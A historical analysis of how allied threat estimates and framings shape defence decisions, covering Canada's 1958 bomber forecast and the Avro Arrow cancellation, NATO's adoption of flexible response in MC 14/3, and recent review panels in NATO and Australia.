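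The final text, the JIC's *The Threat to North America, 1958-1967* (1958), argued from production and from Soviet needs:

1. Soviet factories were building about three Bisons a month and at most two of the other heavy bomber, the Bear. This was far below earlier expectations.
2. Design problems should have been solved after two years of production, so the likelier reason was that missiles were overtaking the bombers.
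3. A missile would give North America about 15 minutes' warning, compared with some hours for an aircraft. Missiles were therefore better for catching American bombers on the ground.
4. Once the Soviet Union had enough reliable missiles, it would have little reason to introduce new bombers or enlarge the force beyond the number forecast for 1960.

The analysts had calculated how many weapons the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases, missile sites and 50 cities, then how many bombers it would need to make up for any shortage of missiles. They were estimating a probable force, as American analysts began to do for missiles in late 1959. The estimate was weakest on the supply of missiles, because the committee admitted that it had no direct evidence of missile production and was offering only one feasible programme.

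Slemon's successor, Air Marshal Hugh Campbell, challenged the fourth step when the Chiefs discussed the paper on 8 January. He did not accept that the Soviet Union would stop expanding its bomber force while it built missiles. Foulkes called this "the crux of the whole matter" and noted that the US Air Force apparently disagreed with the Canadians. The Chiefs asked for small amendments and a comparison with the latest American estimate. The drafting staff made the comparison within a week and found no reason to change the conclusions.

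The amendments moved the expected transition from bombers to missiles slightly later, from 1960 to 1963–64 in the JIC's version of 3 January, to 1961 to about 1965 in the final version of 20 January. The drafters had first seen little justification for any "refinement and improvement" of the bomber threat after 1960, but they later limited that judgement to new types of aircraft. The RCAF's planners also got a footnote, but it concerned the size of Soviet bombs. The Chiefs could not agree and never formally approved the paper, so the committee circulated it anyway.

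### How accurate the forecast was

*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, compares two successive American estimates. These estimates show how quickly the American position changed when read alongside the Canadian forecast and the actual numbers that Barnes gives. All the figures are for heavy bombers and tankers.

| Year | American estimate, November 1957 | Canadian forecast, January 1958 | American estimate, late 1958 | Actual Soviet force |
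|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 150–250 | 100 | 100–125 | About 95 |
| 1960 | 400–600 | 195 | 100–200 | Below 200 |
| 1962 | 400–600 | 180 | 200–300 | Below 200 |
| 1965 | – | 130 | – | Just under 200, the peak |
| 1967 | – | 80 | – | Between about 175 and 200 |

The Canadians were almost exactly right about 1958 and the size of the peak. In about a year the Americans cut their forecast for 1960 by more than half, to a range that included the Canadian figure. Eisenhower's memorandum also records that the American services disagreed about the 1957 estimate. The army, the navy and the Joint Staff thought it too high or favoured its lower end, while the air force wanted the figures to cover bombers alone, which would have made the total force larger.

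The JIC was less accurate about the bomber force's decline. It expected the force to peak in 1960–61 and fall to 80 by 1967. Instead, the force peaked in 1965 and then settled at about 175 until the early 1980s. The RCAF was therefore right that bombers would remain a threat for many years. Barnes suggests one reason the force lasted, which no analyst could have known in 1958. Khrushchev intended to disband it, but the Soviet military was able to resist after the Cuban missile crisis weakened him in 1962.

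The missile forecast was much too high. The committee expected 100 long-range missiles by the end of 1960 and at least 200 more each year, or at least 500 by the end of 1962 and 1,100 by the end of 1965. The Soviet Union deployed only six of its first type, the R-7, and had deployed 197 of its successor, the R-16, by 1965. The difference between missiles produced and missiles deployed is unlikely to explain such a large gap. American estimators also thought in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles in 1962. The Canadians had been sceptical about bombers but shared the American mistake about missiles, which became known as the "missile gap".

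This error matters because the committee expected bombers to decline once missiles were plentiful. It wrote that a new supersonic bomber might carry weapons if the missile programme fell seriously short. The programme did fall short, yet the Soviet Union did not bring a new long-range bomber into service until 1987. The Canadians judged Soviet priorities correctly but badly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union could act on them. Their overestimate also strengthened the case against the Arrow, because it made the bomber threat seem likely to end sooner.

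### American estimates in a Canadian budget dispute

The Chiefs of Staff received the JIC's paper in January 1958 and continued to support the Arrow until the summer. In late May they met General Earle Partridge, the American commander of NORAD, the joint Canadian-American air defence command. He told them that bombers would remain a threat, perhaps a growing one, for at least ten years. Foulkes remarked that this was longer than in Canada's own estimate, and the Chiefs agreed to back an RCAF proposal to continue the programme.

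In June and July, RCAF officers drafted memoranda asking ministers for 37 pre-production aircraft and then full production. They wrote that a recent reassessment showed bombers would remain a "major threat" and that NORAD had confirmed it. The reassessment was the JIC's paper, which forecast that missiles would replace bombers as the main danger. Barnes calls the officers' reading fundamentally distorted. The officers do not seem to have sent the drafts to ministers, but they used the same arguments in briefings for senior officials.

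The other services turned against the Arrow because of its cost. On 15 July Foulkes and the heads of the army and navy concluded that the programme would leave their forces no money for major equipment. Some RCAF officers had doubts too, because the Arrow would use up the funds for replacing Canada's fighters in Europe. The Chiefs gave the defence minister, George Pearkes, a set of options without a recommendation.

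Pearkes went to Washington on 4 and 5 August to ask whether the Americans would buy the aircraft. *Memorandum From the Officer in Charge of Canadian Affairs*, by the State Department official Byrns, reports that he raised its high cost, $500 million. The US Air Force gave him an intelligence briefing that predicted 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1962 and a substantial bomber threat for at least ten years. Later that month Campbell wrote to Pearkes, citing the threat as he understood it from "the various Intelligence Agencies", which evidently did not include the JIC.

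Pearkes was not persuaded. On 8 August, days after the American briefing, he sent the Cabinet Defence Committee a memorandum recommending cancellation. A week later he told its members that the cost was a heavy burden, but also that Soviet bomber production had fallen sharply while missiles had developed quickly. His memorandum of 22 August called the bomber a "subordinate threat" that would decline after 1962–63, wording very close to the JIC's. Barnes thinks Pearkes probably had a copy of the JIC paper, but cannot tell whether the other ministers saw it.

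The cabinet knew that Canada and the United States disagreed about the Soviet bomber fleet. On 28 August 1958 ministers discussed American evidence against the Canadian view, according to the AVRO Museum's catalogue entry *Cabinet Minutes August 28 1958*. Most of their discussion that summer was about jobs and the aircraft industry. On 21 September they cancelled the Arrow's missile and fire-control system and postponed a decision on the rest of the programme for six months.

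### Cost and threat as causes of the cancellation

Foulkes told ministers on 5 February 1959 that the changing threat and advances in missiles gave the Chiefs "grave doubts" about spending so much on a small number of aircraft. The cabinet cancelled the Arrow on 17 February. When Prime Minister John Diefenbaker announced the decision three days later, he relied on the diminished bomber threat and made little mention of cost, which had been the main argument in the first drafts of his statement.

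Barnes regards the escalating cost as the fundamental reason for the cancellation and the intelligence as an important additional one. Earlier decisions support this view. In late 1955 ministers cut the order by almost three-quarters even though the RCAF was describing a growing danger. In the first half of 1958 the Chiefs still supported the aircraft despite a much lower estimate of the bomber threat, and they changed their position only after working out what the Arrow would cost the army and navy.

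But cost and threat are related causes, because whether an interceptor is too expensive depends partly on how many bombers it will have to stop. A force of 200 bombers justifies much less spending than one of 600. The JIC's paper gave Pearkes an answer to the RCAF's best argument for the expense. Without it, he would have had to tell parliament that Canada could not afford a defence against a threat that its main ally considered serious.

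Some historians think the government used the threat as an excuse. Russell Isinger, whose thesis Barnes considers the account of the Arrow most firmly based on archival evidence, calls Diefenbaker's statements misleading because the Chiefs had opposed the arguments in them. Barnes replies that from August 1958 the military's advice to ministers did include the shift from bombers to missiles. He accepts that this reason was also convenient, since citing the cost would have let the Liberal opposition accuse the government of neglecting defence. In 1961 Canada obtained 66 surplus American Voodoo interceptors to police its airspace in peacetime and deal with any remaining bombers. The government evidently still saw a use for interceptors that were cheaper and less ambitious than the Arrow.

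### Whether Washington misled Ottawa

The Liberals asked for evidence that the bomber threat had diminished, and pointed out that US Air Force officers were telling Congress that it had not. The government kept its intelligence secret and never gave a detailed answer. Several writers later concluded that Canada had simply accepted American estimates. Palmiro Campagna, who has written several books on the Arrow, suggested that American intelligence created the bomber gap, which sped up the Arrow programme, and then played down the bomber threat, which helped end it.

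The American advice of 1958 does not fit this theory. Partridge in May and the US Air Force in August both told Canadians that the bomber threat would last, which was an argument for building the Arrow. American estimators reduced their bomber figures late that year, but by then the JIC had held its lower forecast for months and Pearkes had recommended cancellation. Barnes finds no evidence that Washington altered its estimates to influence Canada. But the Canadians depended on their allies for much of the raw information, so any mistakes in it could carry over into their own estimates.

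### Who adopts an ally's estimate

The dispute over the Arrow suggests that the service most willing to support an allied estimate is the one whose programme it favours. The RCAF used American figures in 1955, American and British reports in 1957, and NORAD's opinion in 1958, each time to support the Arrow. An ally's estimate is useful in such a dispute because the ally is known to have more sources and its analysts are not present to answer questions. The RCAF could cite the conclusion of a US Air Force briefing without having to defend the evidence for it.

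Domestic estimates can gain support in the same way. The heads of the army and navy had the JIC's paper for six months but made little use of it until the Arrow threatened their budgets. Their reasons for accepting it were no better than the RCAF's for rejecting it, though the paper proved more accurate on bombers.

Ingalls is the main exception. Although his service stood to gain from a high estimate, he judged in 1957 that the joint figures lacked credibility because they rested on the maximum-capability assumption. Barnes thinks the air intelligence directorate would have moved much closer to the American view without firm backing from Ingalls and his predecessor. Procedure also helped, because the Chiefs decided by consensus and no single service could rewrite the JIC's conclusions.

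In December 1957 the committee's chairman, Bill Crean, told Campbell that its assessments should go "straight to the top" without changes by planners or commanders. Campbell disagreed, answering that some senior officers might have better judgement than the analysts.

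## How an ally's deterrence argument becomes alliance policy: NATO and flexible response, 1961–1968

In the 1960s NATO's members argued over what would keep the Soviet Union from attacking, rather than over how many bombers it would build, as Canadian officials had in the 1950s. The United States wanted its allies to accept a new deterrence argument. A deterrence argument is a claim that a given force or threat will stop an adversary from attacking, together with the premises behind that claim. The allies heard the full American argument in May 1962 and adopted a version of it in December 1967.

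### Massive retaliation

In 1952 NATO set itself a goal of 96 divisions within 90 days of mobilisation, which its members soon found they could not afford. The Eisenhower administration was turning to nuclear weapons as a cheaper source of military strength and pressed the allies to do the same. Pedlow traces this shift in *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*. In MC 48, a paper approved in November 1954, the national chiefs of staff on NATO's Military Committee asked for authority to plan on using nuclear weapons "from the outset", even if Soviet forces attacked without them. They carried the idea into MC 14/2, which became NATO's overall strategy in May 1957.

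This doctrine is known as massive retaliation, but it allowed some flexibility. Under MC 14/2, conventional forces could deal with incursions and other local attacks, but NATO ruled out any concept of limited war with the Soviet Union. The Dutch representative thought this "too categorical". The North Atlantic Council, in which all members sit, approved the paper but let any delegation ask for changes later, according to NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/2(Revised)* (1957).

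Like the counter-threat that Frisch and Peierls proposed in 1940, massive retaliation relied on the enemy believing that a government would use the weapon. The threat was easier to believe while Soviet forces could not reach the United States. After Sputnik, European leaders began to fear that, as President Charles de Gaulle of France argued, no American president would "exchange Chicago for Lyon".

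### The American case

In 1958 Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers give up their position in West Berlin, and the crisis that followed showed the Kennedy administration how few choices it had. General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, reported that a column sent to reopen the road to the city would probably get about 25 miles into East Germany if the Soviet army resisted. Kugler (1991) adds in the RAND study *The Great Strategy Debate* that NATO's only answer to a Soviet counterattack would have been immediate, large-scale use of nuclear weapons.

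Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, put the case for a new strategy to NATO ministers in Athens on 5 May 1962, and developed it over the following months. It had four premises:

1. The Soviet Union could now answer a nuclear attack in kind, so it might not believe that NATO would start a nuclear war over a small attack.
2. Small attacks and probes of weak points were much more likely than an all-out invasion.
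3. Soviet conventional forces were weaker than NATO assumed, so a conventional defence could work.
4. Western Europe had recovered from the war and could afford a moderate increase in its forces.

McNamara concluded that NATO should build conventional forces strong enough to contain a major attack for as long as possible, and preferably to defeat it. If NATO used nuclear weapons, it should use them in controlled steps and spare cities where it could. This strategy is called flexible response. Its conventional part was a form of deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Australia adopted deterrence by denial in the 2020s.

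McNamara repeated much of this in public at the University of Michigan a few weeks later. He had not fully consulted the allies before speaking in Athens, and the Michigan speech turned an internal NATO matter into a public quarrel.

### The recount of Soviet divisions

The third premise contradicted what Western governments had believed for a decade. They believed the Soviet army had 175 combat-ready divisions, while NATO had about 25 immediately available in Central Europe. At a ratio of seven to one, spending on conventional defence looked like a waste.

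From 1961, two of McNamara's staffs worked with the CIA to test the figure of 175 Soviet divisions. Fully equipping that many would have cost about four times what the United States spent on its own army, which was improbable for a poorer country. The Soviet army had about two million soldiers, or some 11,400 per division. A Soviet-style division needed 9,000 to 11,000, so almost nobody would have been left for supply, training and headquarters. The analysts concluded that at least half the divisions had only 10 to 50 percent of their men and would need weeks or months to fill up with reservists.

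They next estimated how many divisions could attack Central Europe, and when. Some divisions would have to guard the flanks or stay in reserve, and roads and supplies limited the rest.

| | Earlier belief | McNamara's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions available for an attack | 175 Soviet | 57 Warsaw Pact at once, 90–100 at most |
| Ground balance at the start | 7 to 1 | 2 or 3 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | Nearly 3 to 1 | About equal |

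The old figure assumed maximum Soviet capability by treating every Soviet division as ready and free to attack in one place. The recount mattered because NATO's planners thought a purely conventional defence against about 90 divisions would take 50 to 60 of their own, which was a demanding but conceivable goal.

The recount is open to doubt for several reasons. McNamara suspected the answer before he had the data, and he needed a low number to support his strategy, just as the US Air Force had needed a high one to support its budget. His analysis was still incomplete when he spoke at Athens. Kugler, who thinks it was right, draws mainly on McNamara's own statements and testimony, and notes that senior American and allied officers remained doubtful about NATO's chances. The comparisons of quality were the least certain part. McNamara's analysts gave NATO a four-to-one advantage in attacking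 ground targets from the air, while the US Air Force accepted only two to one. The manpower argument is much stronger, since it depends only on a total and simple arithmetic.

European governments had their own reason to prefer the old count of 175 Soviet divisions. They could use it to justify not buying more conventional forces, because nobody could blame a government for failing to match an army that large. The Canadian air force, by contrast, had used high estimates to justify buying an interceptor.

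### European objections and American replies

De Gaulle's government rejected the American case outright. Britain accepted the need for more flexibility, but wanted forces that could hold for a few days before NATO used nuclear weapons, whereas McNamara wanted about three months. The West German government leaned towards keeping the old doctrine, although many of its army officers wanted stronger conventional forces. A few years earlier, at Washington's request, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had fought a bitter domestic battle to equip the German military for nuclear war.

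Many Europeans objected most to flexible response's effect on deterrence. They believed the danger of nuclear war held the Soviet Union back. If NATO made escalation slower and easier to control, it would reduce that danger and make an attack more tempting. McNamara replied that Moscow no longer believed in massive retaliation. He thought stronger conventional forces would leave the Soviet Union to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and that this gain would far outweigh any loss from a less automatic response.

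A simplified inequality shows where the two sides parted. Let G be what the Soviet Union would gain by winning, s its chance of winning a conventional war, L its loss in a nuclear war, and p the chance, as Soviet leaders see it, that NATO would use nuclear weapons. Ignoring the cost of a failed conventional attack, the Soviet Union stays at home when

pL > (1 − p)sG

Suppose L is 100 times G. If a conventional attack is certain to succeed (s = 1), NATO needs p to be about 1 percent. If stronger NATO forces cut s to one half, p needs to be only about 0.5 percent. The build-up therefore strengthens deterrence unless it also makes Soviet leaders at least halve their estimate of p. The Europeans feared that it would, while the Americans thought p was already very low for small attacks. Neither side could measure p, so even an accurate recount of divisions could not settle this part of the argument.

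The Europeans also objected to the cost. West German income per head in 1961 was only 40 percent of the American level, and governments wanted to put money into industry. McNamara answered that the NATO countries were far richer than the Warsaw Pact and lacked only the will. In *Remarks by Secretary McNamara* (1963), he again chided them for spending too little and linked this to the American balance of payments deficit. Kugler thinks cost was a secondary issue. Most governments privately agreed that even limited spending would do a lot of good, but they resisted because McNamara had presented the build-up as a way to depend less on nuclear weapons.

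Their third objection was that the strategy exposed Europe to a limited war. The United States seemed willing to fight a conventional or even a tactical nuclear war in Europe, but not to risk its own survival. Soviet leaders might accept a war on those terms, since their own territory would also be spared. Macintyre writes in *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of 'flexible response'* that Germans found both a failure of deterrence and a conventional battle on their own territory too serious to contemplate. He adds that Britain partly shared their concern.

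McNamara pointed out that the United States was deploying more than 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons to Europe, which a country trying to disengage would hardly do. The allies answered that most of these could not reach the Soviet Union, and that those that could were under American control.

McNamara's later recollections, published by the National Security Archive, support the allies' suspicion. He recalled concluding within months of taking office that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons first against an enemy that also had them: "If you do, it's suicide." He said flexible response was based on that conclusion. At Athens he had assured the allies that the nuclear guarantee was intact. If his memory is accurate, de Gaulle had understood his private view quite well, although a later president might have disagreed with McNamara.

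### From Athens to MC 14/3

Three bodies handled the strategy after Athens. The Military Committee drafted it and advised on it. The Defence Planning Committee, which the allies set up in 1963 to oversee force planning, became the body in which ministers made defence decisions without France. The Nuclear Planning Group gave some defence ministers a part in nuclear planning.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
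| April 1961 | Kennedy's officials receive orders to seek change through "a constructive interpretation of existing doctrine" |
| May 1962 | McNamara speaks in Athens; ministers agree guidelines on consulting each other before nuclear use |
| September 1963 | The Military Committee completes a draft, MC 100/1, with three stages of defence |
| Autumn 1963 | Work on the draft stops |
| March 1966 | France announces that it will leave the integrated command |
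| October 1966 | The Military Committee reassesses the threat and calls for flexibility |
| December 1966 | Ministers create the Nuclear Planning Group |
| April 1967 | The group holds its first meeting, in Washington |
| 9 May 1967 | The Defence Planning Committee issues guidance for a new strategy |
| 16 September 1967 | The Military Committee approves MC 14/3 |
| 12 December 1967 | The Defence Planning Committee adopts it |
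| 16 January 1968 | NATO issues the final text |

The 1963 draft was close to the final strategy. It provided for conventional defence, then tactical nuclear weapons under certain conditions, then the gradual use of strategic nuclear weapons. Pedlow sees no possibility that France would have accepted it, even with reservations, and several other members were uneasy about its more radical ideas. The Johnson administration was soon preoccupied with Vietnam, and nobody made progress for three years.

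### What ended the delay

France stayed in the alliance but left its joint military command in 1966. The other 14 members could then settle defence questions in the Defence Planning Committee, and the Military Committee resumed work on the strategy within seven months. French opposition had clearly been the main obstacle, but its removal does not explain why the other doubters accepted the strategy.

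For them, consultation on nuclear plans probably mattered more. The allies had spent years discussing whether they should own or control nuclear weapons. In May 1965 McNamara proposed instead that defence ministers study ways to take part in planning. Ministers from ten countries, without France, first met that November, and a working group of five (West Germany, Italy, Turkey, Britain and the United States) met four times in 1966. The permanent Nuclear Planning Group that followed had seven members, with some seats rotating, under a committee open to every ally. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), ministers at the group's first meeting reviewed the Soviet nuclear threat, judged existing strategic forces and plans adequate, and commissioned studies on tactical weapons.

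The group gave no ally control over American weapons, but it let the Germans and others see and question plans they had previously taken on trust, much as joint drafting had done for Canada in 1948. Because this work began before the French withdrawal and continued after it, we cannot tell from the dates alone whether the work or the withdrawal mattered more. Kugler adds a third cause, NATO's decision to move its defence line forward to the border between the two German states, which made the West German government more willing to compromise.

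In 1963 officers had drafted a strategy before ministers agreed on its content, but in 1967 the allies changed the order and ministers issued their guidance first. According to the cover note to NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968), the Military Committee accepted that this guidance would prevail wherever the committee's own wording differed.

MC 14/3 provides for three responses to an attack:

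- Direct defence means defeating the attack at the level at which the enemy chooses to fight.
- Deliberate escalation means raising the scope or intensity of the fighting in steps, for example by opening another front or using a nuclear weapon as a demonstration.
- General nuclear response means massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, cities.

American officials could find their own strategy in this text, since NATO's first aim would be to stop an attack without escalating, and it should use nuclear weapons only after political, economic and conventional means had failed. German and British officials could point to other provisions, under which the threat of escalation was the "main deterrence" to anything short of a full nuclear attack, NATO had to be ready to escalate at all times, and even direct defence could include nuclear weapons. The text set no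 length for the conventional phase, which left unresolved the gap between Britain's few days and McNamara's three months.

Canadian and American drafters had also used vague wording to cover disagreements, which misled their planners. The vagueness of MC 14/3 had a second use, because the strategy required that the enemy be unable to predict NATO's response. Pedlow credits this room for interpretation with keeping the strategy in force until 1991, far longer than any earlier one.

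MC 14/3 gave no number of Soviet divisions and still described Soviet conventional strength as "massive". The allies had accepted a version of McNamara's conclusion without formally endorsing the recount he had used to support it.

### Forces and budgets

Allied defence spending rose an average of 22 percent in Kennedy's first year, before the Athens speech. West Germany's rose by half, mainly to pay for rearmament it had planned long before. Progress then slowed. Papers Past's *Conventional Arms*, a contemporary newspaper report, reported that at the end of 1962 NATO had still not reached its old goal of 30 combat-ready divisions in Central Europe, and that Britain and France were behind on their pledges.

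Kugler counts the divisions that NATO could have fielded in Central Europe at different times after mobilisation.

| Year | At once | After 30–45 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 17 | 22 | 40 |
| 1969 | 24 | 37 | 52 |

Most of the growth came from the 12 divisions of the new West German army and from McNamara's reforms, which allowed American units to reach Europe sooner. Both were funded and under way years before NATO adopted MC 14/3, and Kugler argues that they made the new strategy possible. Ministers did not approve MC 48/3, the companion paper on how to carry out the strategy, until December 1969. By then NATO could field the 30 divisions that the old nuclear strategy required within about a month, but it needed 90 days to reach the lower end of the 50 to 60 divisions that a purely conventional defence required.

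## How outside review panels take up allied framings today

In the 1960s, NATO's ministers and officers wrote their new strategy themselves. In 2020, when the alliance had to decide how far to share an American view of China, its secretary general first appointed ten outsiders to think about its future. Japan, Australia and Britain have also asked outside panels to review their defence. These panels often work with an ally's framing, meaning the terms the ally uses to describe an adversary, rather than with numbers such as a count of bombers. A framing is harder to check than a number because nobody can later show that a "competitor" was really a "rival".

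### How an appointed panel works

Whoever appoints a panel writes its terms of reference, which set its questions and often the limits of its review. In 2024 the British government told its reviewers to treat the nuclear deterrent as settled and to work within a planned rise in defence spending to 2.5 percent of national income.

A panel that has seen secret papers may report in two versions. Australia's reviewers in 2022–23 were Stephen Smith, a former defence minister, and Sir Angus Houston, a former chief of the defence force. They gave the government a classified report, and the government published a shorter version. Readers of a public version get the conclusions without most of the evidence, as readers of the American estimate on Iraq did in 2002.

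| Panel | Appointed by | Members | Time taken | Official reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higuchi panel, Japan | Prime minister, February 1994 | 9 | About six months | A new defence outline, November 1995 |
| Reflection Group, NATO | Secretary general, spring 2020 | 10 | Nearly eight months | The secretary general's own proposals to leaders, June 2021 |
| Defence Strategic Review, Australia | Government, August 2022 | 2 | About six months | A response printed with the public version, April 2023 |
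| Strategic Defence Review, Britain | Prime minister, July 2024 | 3 | Nearly 11 months | All 62 recommendations accepted, June 2025 |

Some panels consult allies much more than others. NATO's group held more than 90 video meetings with over 200 people, including officials from all 30 member governments. It spoke to the North Atlantic Council four times, the last time the day before it agreed its text. Its members acted as independent experts but knew what each government would accept.

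A government can accept a recommendation "in principle", as Australia's did with many of its reviewers' proposals, and decide later whether to pay for it.

### How China entered NATO's texts

In December 2017 the White House classed China and Russia as "revisionist powers". A month later the Pentagon built a defence strategy on that view and published an 11-page summary of the secret text. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) called China a "strategic competitor" that wanted to dominate the Indo-Pacific in the near term and later displace the United States as the leading world power. It described competition between states as having replaced terrorism as the main American concern. Elbridge Colby, the official who presented the strategy to reporters, called it "not a strategy of confrontation", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018).

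When NATO leaders met near London in December 2019, the alliance's strategy, the 2010 Strategic Concept, did not mention China. The United States led the effort to change that, but even NATO diplomats doubted that the alliance was up to the task, Reuters reported in *Long focused on Russia, NATO widens gaze toward China*. In the *London Declaration* (2019), the leaders recognised that China's influence and policies presented "both opportunities and challenges". They also asked Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg for a "reflection process" on the alliance's political role.

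The two chairs of Stoltenberg's Reflection Group were Thomas de Maizière, a former German defence minister, and A. Wess Mitchell, who had run European policy at the State Department from 2017 to 2019, under the administration that wrote the American strategies. The group's three tasks concerned allied unity, consultation and NATO's political tools, and none mentioned China.

In November 2020 the group published *NATO 2030* (de Maizière, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020), which called China a "full-spectrum systemic rival" and urged NATO to give much more time and political attention to the security problems China posed. The report made 138 recommendations, starting with a new Strategic Concept. Leaders agreed to develop one in June 2021 and adopted it in Madrid a year later, roughly on the timetable the group had proposed.

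| Date | Text | Wording on China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | American defence strategy | "strategic competitor"; seeks "Indo-Pacific regional hegemony" |
| December 2019 | NATO leaders, London | "both opportunities and challenges" |
| November 2020 | Reflection Group | "full-spectrum systemic rival" |
| June 2021 | NATO leaders, Brussels | "systemic challenges" to the rules-based order |
| June 2022 | NATO's Strategic Concept | Ambitions and policies that "challenge our interests, security and values" |

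The wording on China hardened until 2020 and then softened. NATO's governments did not repeat the panel's word "rival". The Strategic Concept (NATO, 2022) listed the political, economic and military tools China used to project power, but kept the word "threat" for Russia and terrorism. Agence Europe counted two paragraphs on China in the document.

### Whose view of China NATO adopted

Washington put China on NATO's agenda, but much of the vocabulary was European. In 2019, several months before the London meeting, the EU had described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. The Reflection Group adopted "systemic rival" and left out the American term "revisionist power". This may have made the American concern easier for Europeans to accept, since they had already agreed to the EU's wording.

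The group also left out the most serious part of the American threat model, the Pentagon's claim that China intended to displace the United States. It cited published Chinese aims, such as leading the world in artificial intelligence by 2030, and said that China was not currently a direct military threat to the Euro-Atlantic area. It thought that China would become more likely to project military power there in the longer term, but gave no date or probability.

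The group endorsed the framing before anyone at NATO had done the assessment behind it. It recommended that NATO expand its work on Chinese technology, set up a special unit to study cooperation between Russia and China, and consider an office for net assessment, the systematic comparison of one's own strengths and weaknesses with an adversary's. The Pentagon has had such an office since the 1970s. The proposals were sensible, but a body that already calls China a systemic rival is unlikely to appoint analysts who will conclude otherwise.

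Several allies had reasons largely unrelated to China for agreeing with Washington. At the London meeting, Presidents Trump and Macron were quarrelling over whether NATO still worked, and War on the Rocks credits the meeting's success largely to China. After the Reflection Group reported, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) argued that keeping the United States committed to Europe would require supporting some American actions towards China. Other allies had reasons to hold back. Germany's trade with China was worth more than €212 billion in 2020 (Reuters, 2021), and British Prime Minister Boris Johnson said nobody at the Brussels summit wanted a new Cold War.

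There is also evidence that Europeans were forming their own view of China. *The Impact of Evolving Threat Perceptions on the Transatlantic Alliance*, from the British defence institute RUSI, traces the change in European opinion to China's conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic and its later support for Russia's war in Ukraine. Several allies had blamed actors in China for cyberattacks on them. American pressure explains the timing of the London sentence better than it explains the tougher wording of 2021 and 2022.

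*Peace research perspectives on NATO 2030* (2021), a collection of ten critical essays on the Reflection Group's work, objected that the group's approach would help entrench a rivalry between three blocs. The objection concerned the effect of the framing more than its accuracy. If NATO treats China and Russia as a joint challenge, the two have more reason to cooperate. The Reflection Group recognised that they might cooperate more closely, but treated this as something for NATO to monitor, not something it might cause.

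NATO endorsed the American view, the second of the four stages, but went no further. By 2025 the alliance's planners were asking members for forces to carry out plans against Russia. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, four months before the Madrid summit, had made the choice easy. It also made the group's advice to combine deterrence and dialogue in dealing with Moscow out of date.

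### Australia gives up ten years of warning

For decades Australian planners assumed they would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack. No country in the region had the forces to invade, and building them would take so long that Australia could keep a small core force and expand it when the danger appeared. This approach works only if the warning lasts longer than the government needs to notice the threat, decide to respond and build up its forces.

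In the Defence Strategic Update of July 2020, Scott Morrison's government said the assumption that Australia would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack was "no longer an appropriate basis for defence planning". It cited military modernisation in the Indo-Pacific and coercion short of war, and planned to spend about A$270 billion on equipment over ten years.

After taking office in 2022, Anthony Albanese's government commissioned Houston and Smith to review the armed forces. They described China's military build-up as the largest of any country since the Second World War and said China had not explained its purpose. They judged that the United States was "no longer the unipolar leader of the Indo-Pacific". They recommended a strategy of denial, which would make it too difficult for an adversary to operate in Australia's northern sea and air approaches.

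The government acted on several proposals at once. It cut a planned order of infantry fighting vehicles from 450 to 129 and brought forward the purchase of landing craft and long-range rockets. The army's longest-range weapon had been a gun that fired about 40 km, and the new missiles were to reach more than 500 km. This was a real change in the plan, because heavy armoured vehicles are of little use against a fleet 400 km offshore.

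The first National Defence Strategy, in April 2024, centred Australian planning on denial. It added about A$50 billion over ten years and was meant to raise defence spending to about 2.4 percent of national income by 2033–34. The government also committed to a new strategy every two years, starting in 2026, so that no panel's assumptions could last as long as the ten-year rule had.

Australia's largest defence purchase fits poorly with its 2020 judgement that it can no longer expect ten years' warning of a major attack, because the submarines will take more than ten years to arrive. Under AUKUS, the partnership with the United States and Britain announced in 2021, Australia plans to receive its first American nuclear-powered submarines in the early 2030s and the first of a new class in the early 2040s. The submarines may still be worth having, but the missiles and the northern bases address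 the shorter warning time more directly.

### American influence and Australian reasons

The phrase "strategy of denial" appeared in Australian defence planning decades before Colby, who presented the 2018 American strategy, published *The Strategy of Denial* in 2021. His book argued for stopping China from seizing Taiwan. Paul Dibb, a defence official and academic, had proposed a strategy of denial in a review he wrote for the Australian defence minister in 1986. Critics in Australia and the United States thought it too inward-looking, and the government's 1987 white paper kept much of the substance under another name.

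Frühling (2024), in *U.S.-Australia Alliance Force Posture, Policy, and Planning*, regards the new policy as a more active version of the 1987 one. In Colby's strategy, denial protects Taiwan and the regional balance of power, whereas in Australia's it protects the northern approaches. The same weapon therefore has a different purpose in each country's plans. A Tomahawk cruise missile gives Japan or South Korea a way to hit an attacker's homeland, but Australia is so far from potential attackers that the missile mainly helps it cover the surrounding seas.

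Frühling also finds that the Australian documents describe the danger differently from American officials. The 2024 strategy refers to strategic competition between the United States and China, as if Australia were an onlooker, while American officials describe a Chinese attempt to dominate the region. Neither the 2023 review nor the 2024 strategy sets out which tasks each ally would perform in a war. The annual statements by Australian and American foreign and defence ministers linked the allies' military cooperation to deterrence from 2020 to 2022, but not in 2023 or 2024.

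American influence is easier to see in bases and equipment. Australia agreed to expand the Tindal air base to host six American B-52 bombers, and up to four American submarines are to rotate through Perth from 2027. In 2015 and 2019, Australian ministers had quickly rejected public suggestions that American bombers or new missiles might be stationed in Australia. Frühling thinks they became more willing because Chinese economic and political coercion had changed Australian opinion. If he is right, that coercion did more than American persuasion to open the bases.

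Frühling argues that the two allies had long lacked a shared sense of threat and urgency, at least in the wider government in Canberra. Australia's 2020 decision that it could no longer count on ten years' warning does not necessarily contradict him, because a government can worry about its own defence without agreeing with its ally about what to do together. His evidence comes mostly from public documents, and he accepts that the two countries may have secret agreements. In 2020 they began work on a classified statement of principles for defence cooperation, so the public record probably understates how far they agree.

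Some Australian experts also question how much help the United States could send. Rod Lyon of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Dodge (2024), for *Trends in Allied Assurance*, that demand for American protection would exceed supply over the next decade. Dodge interviewed little more than a dozen experts across several countries, but Lyon's reasoning resembles that of the 2023 review, in which Australia has to do more because its ally can do less.

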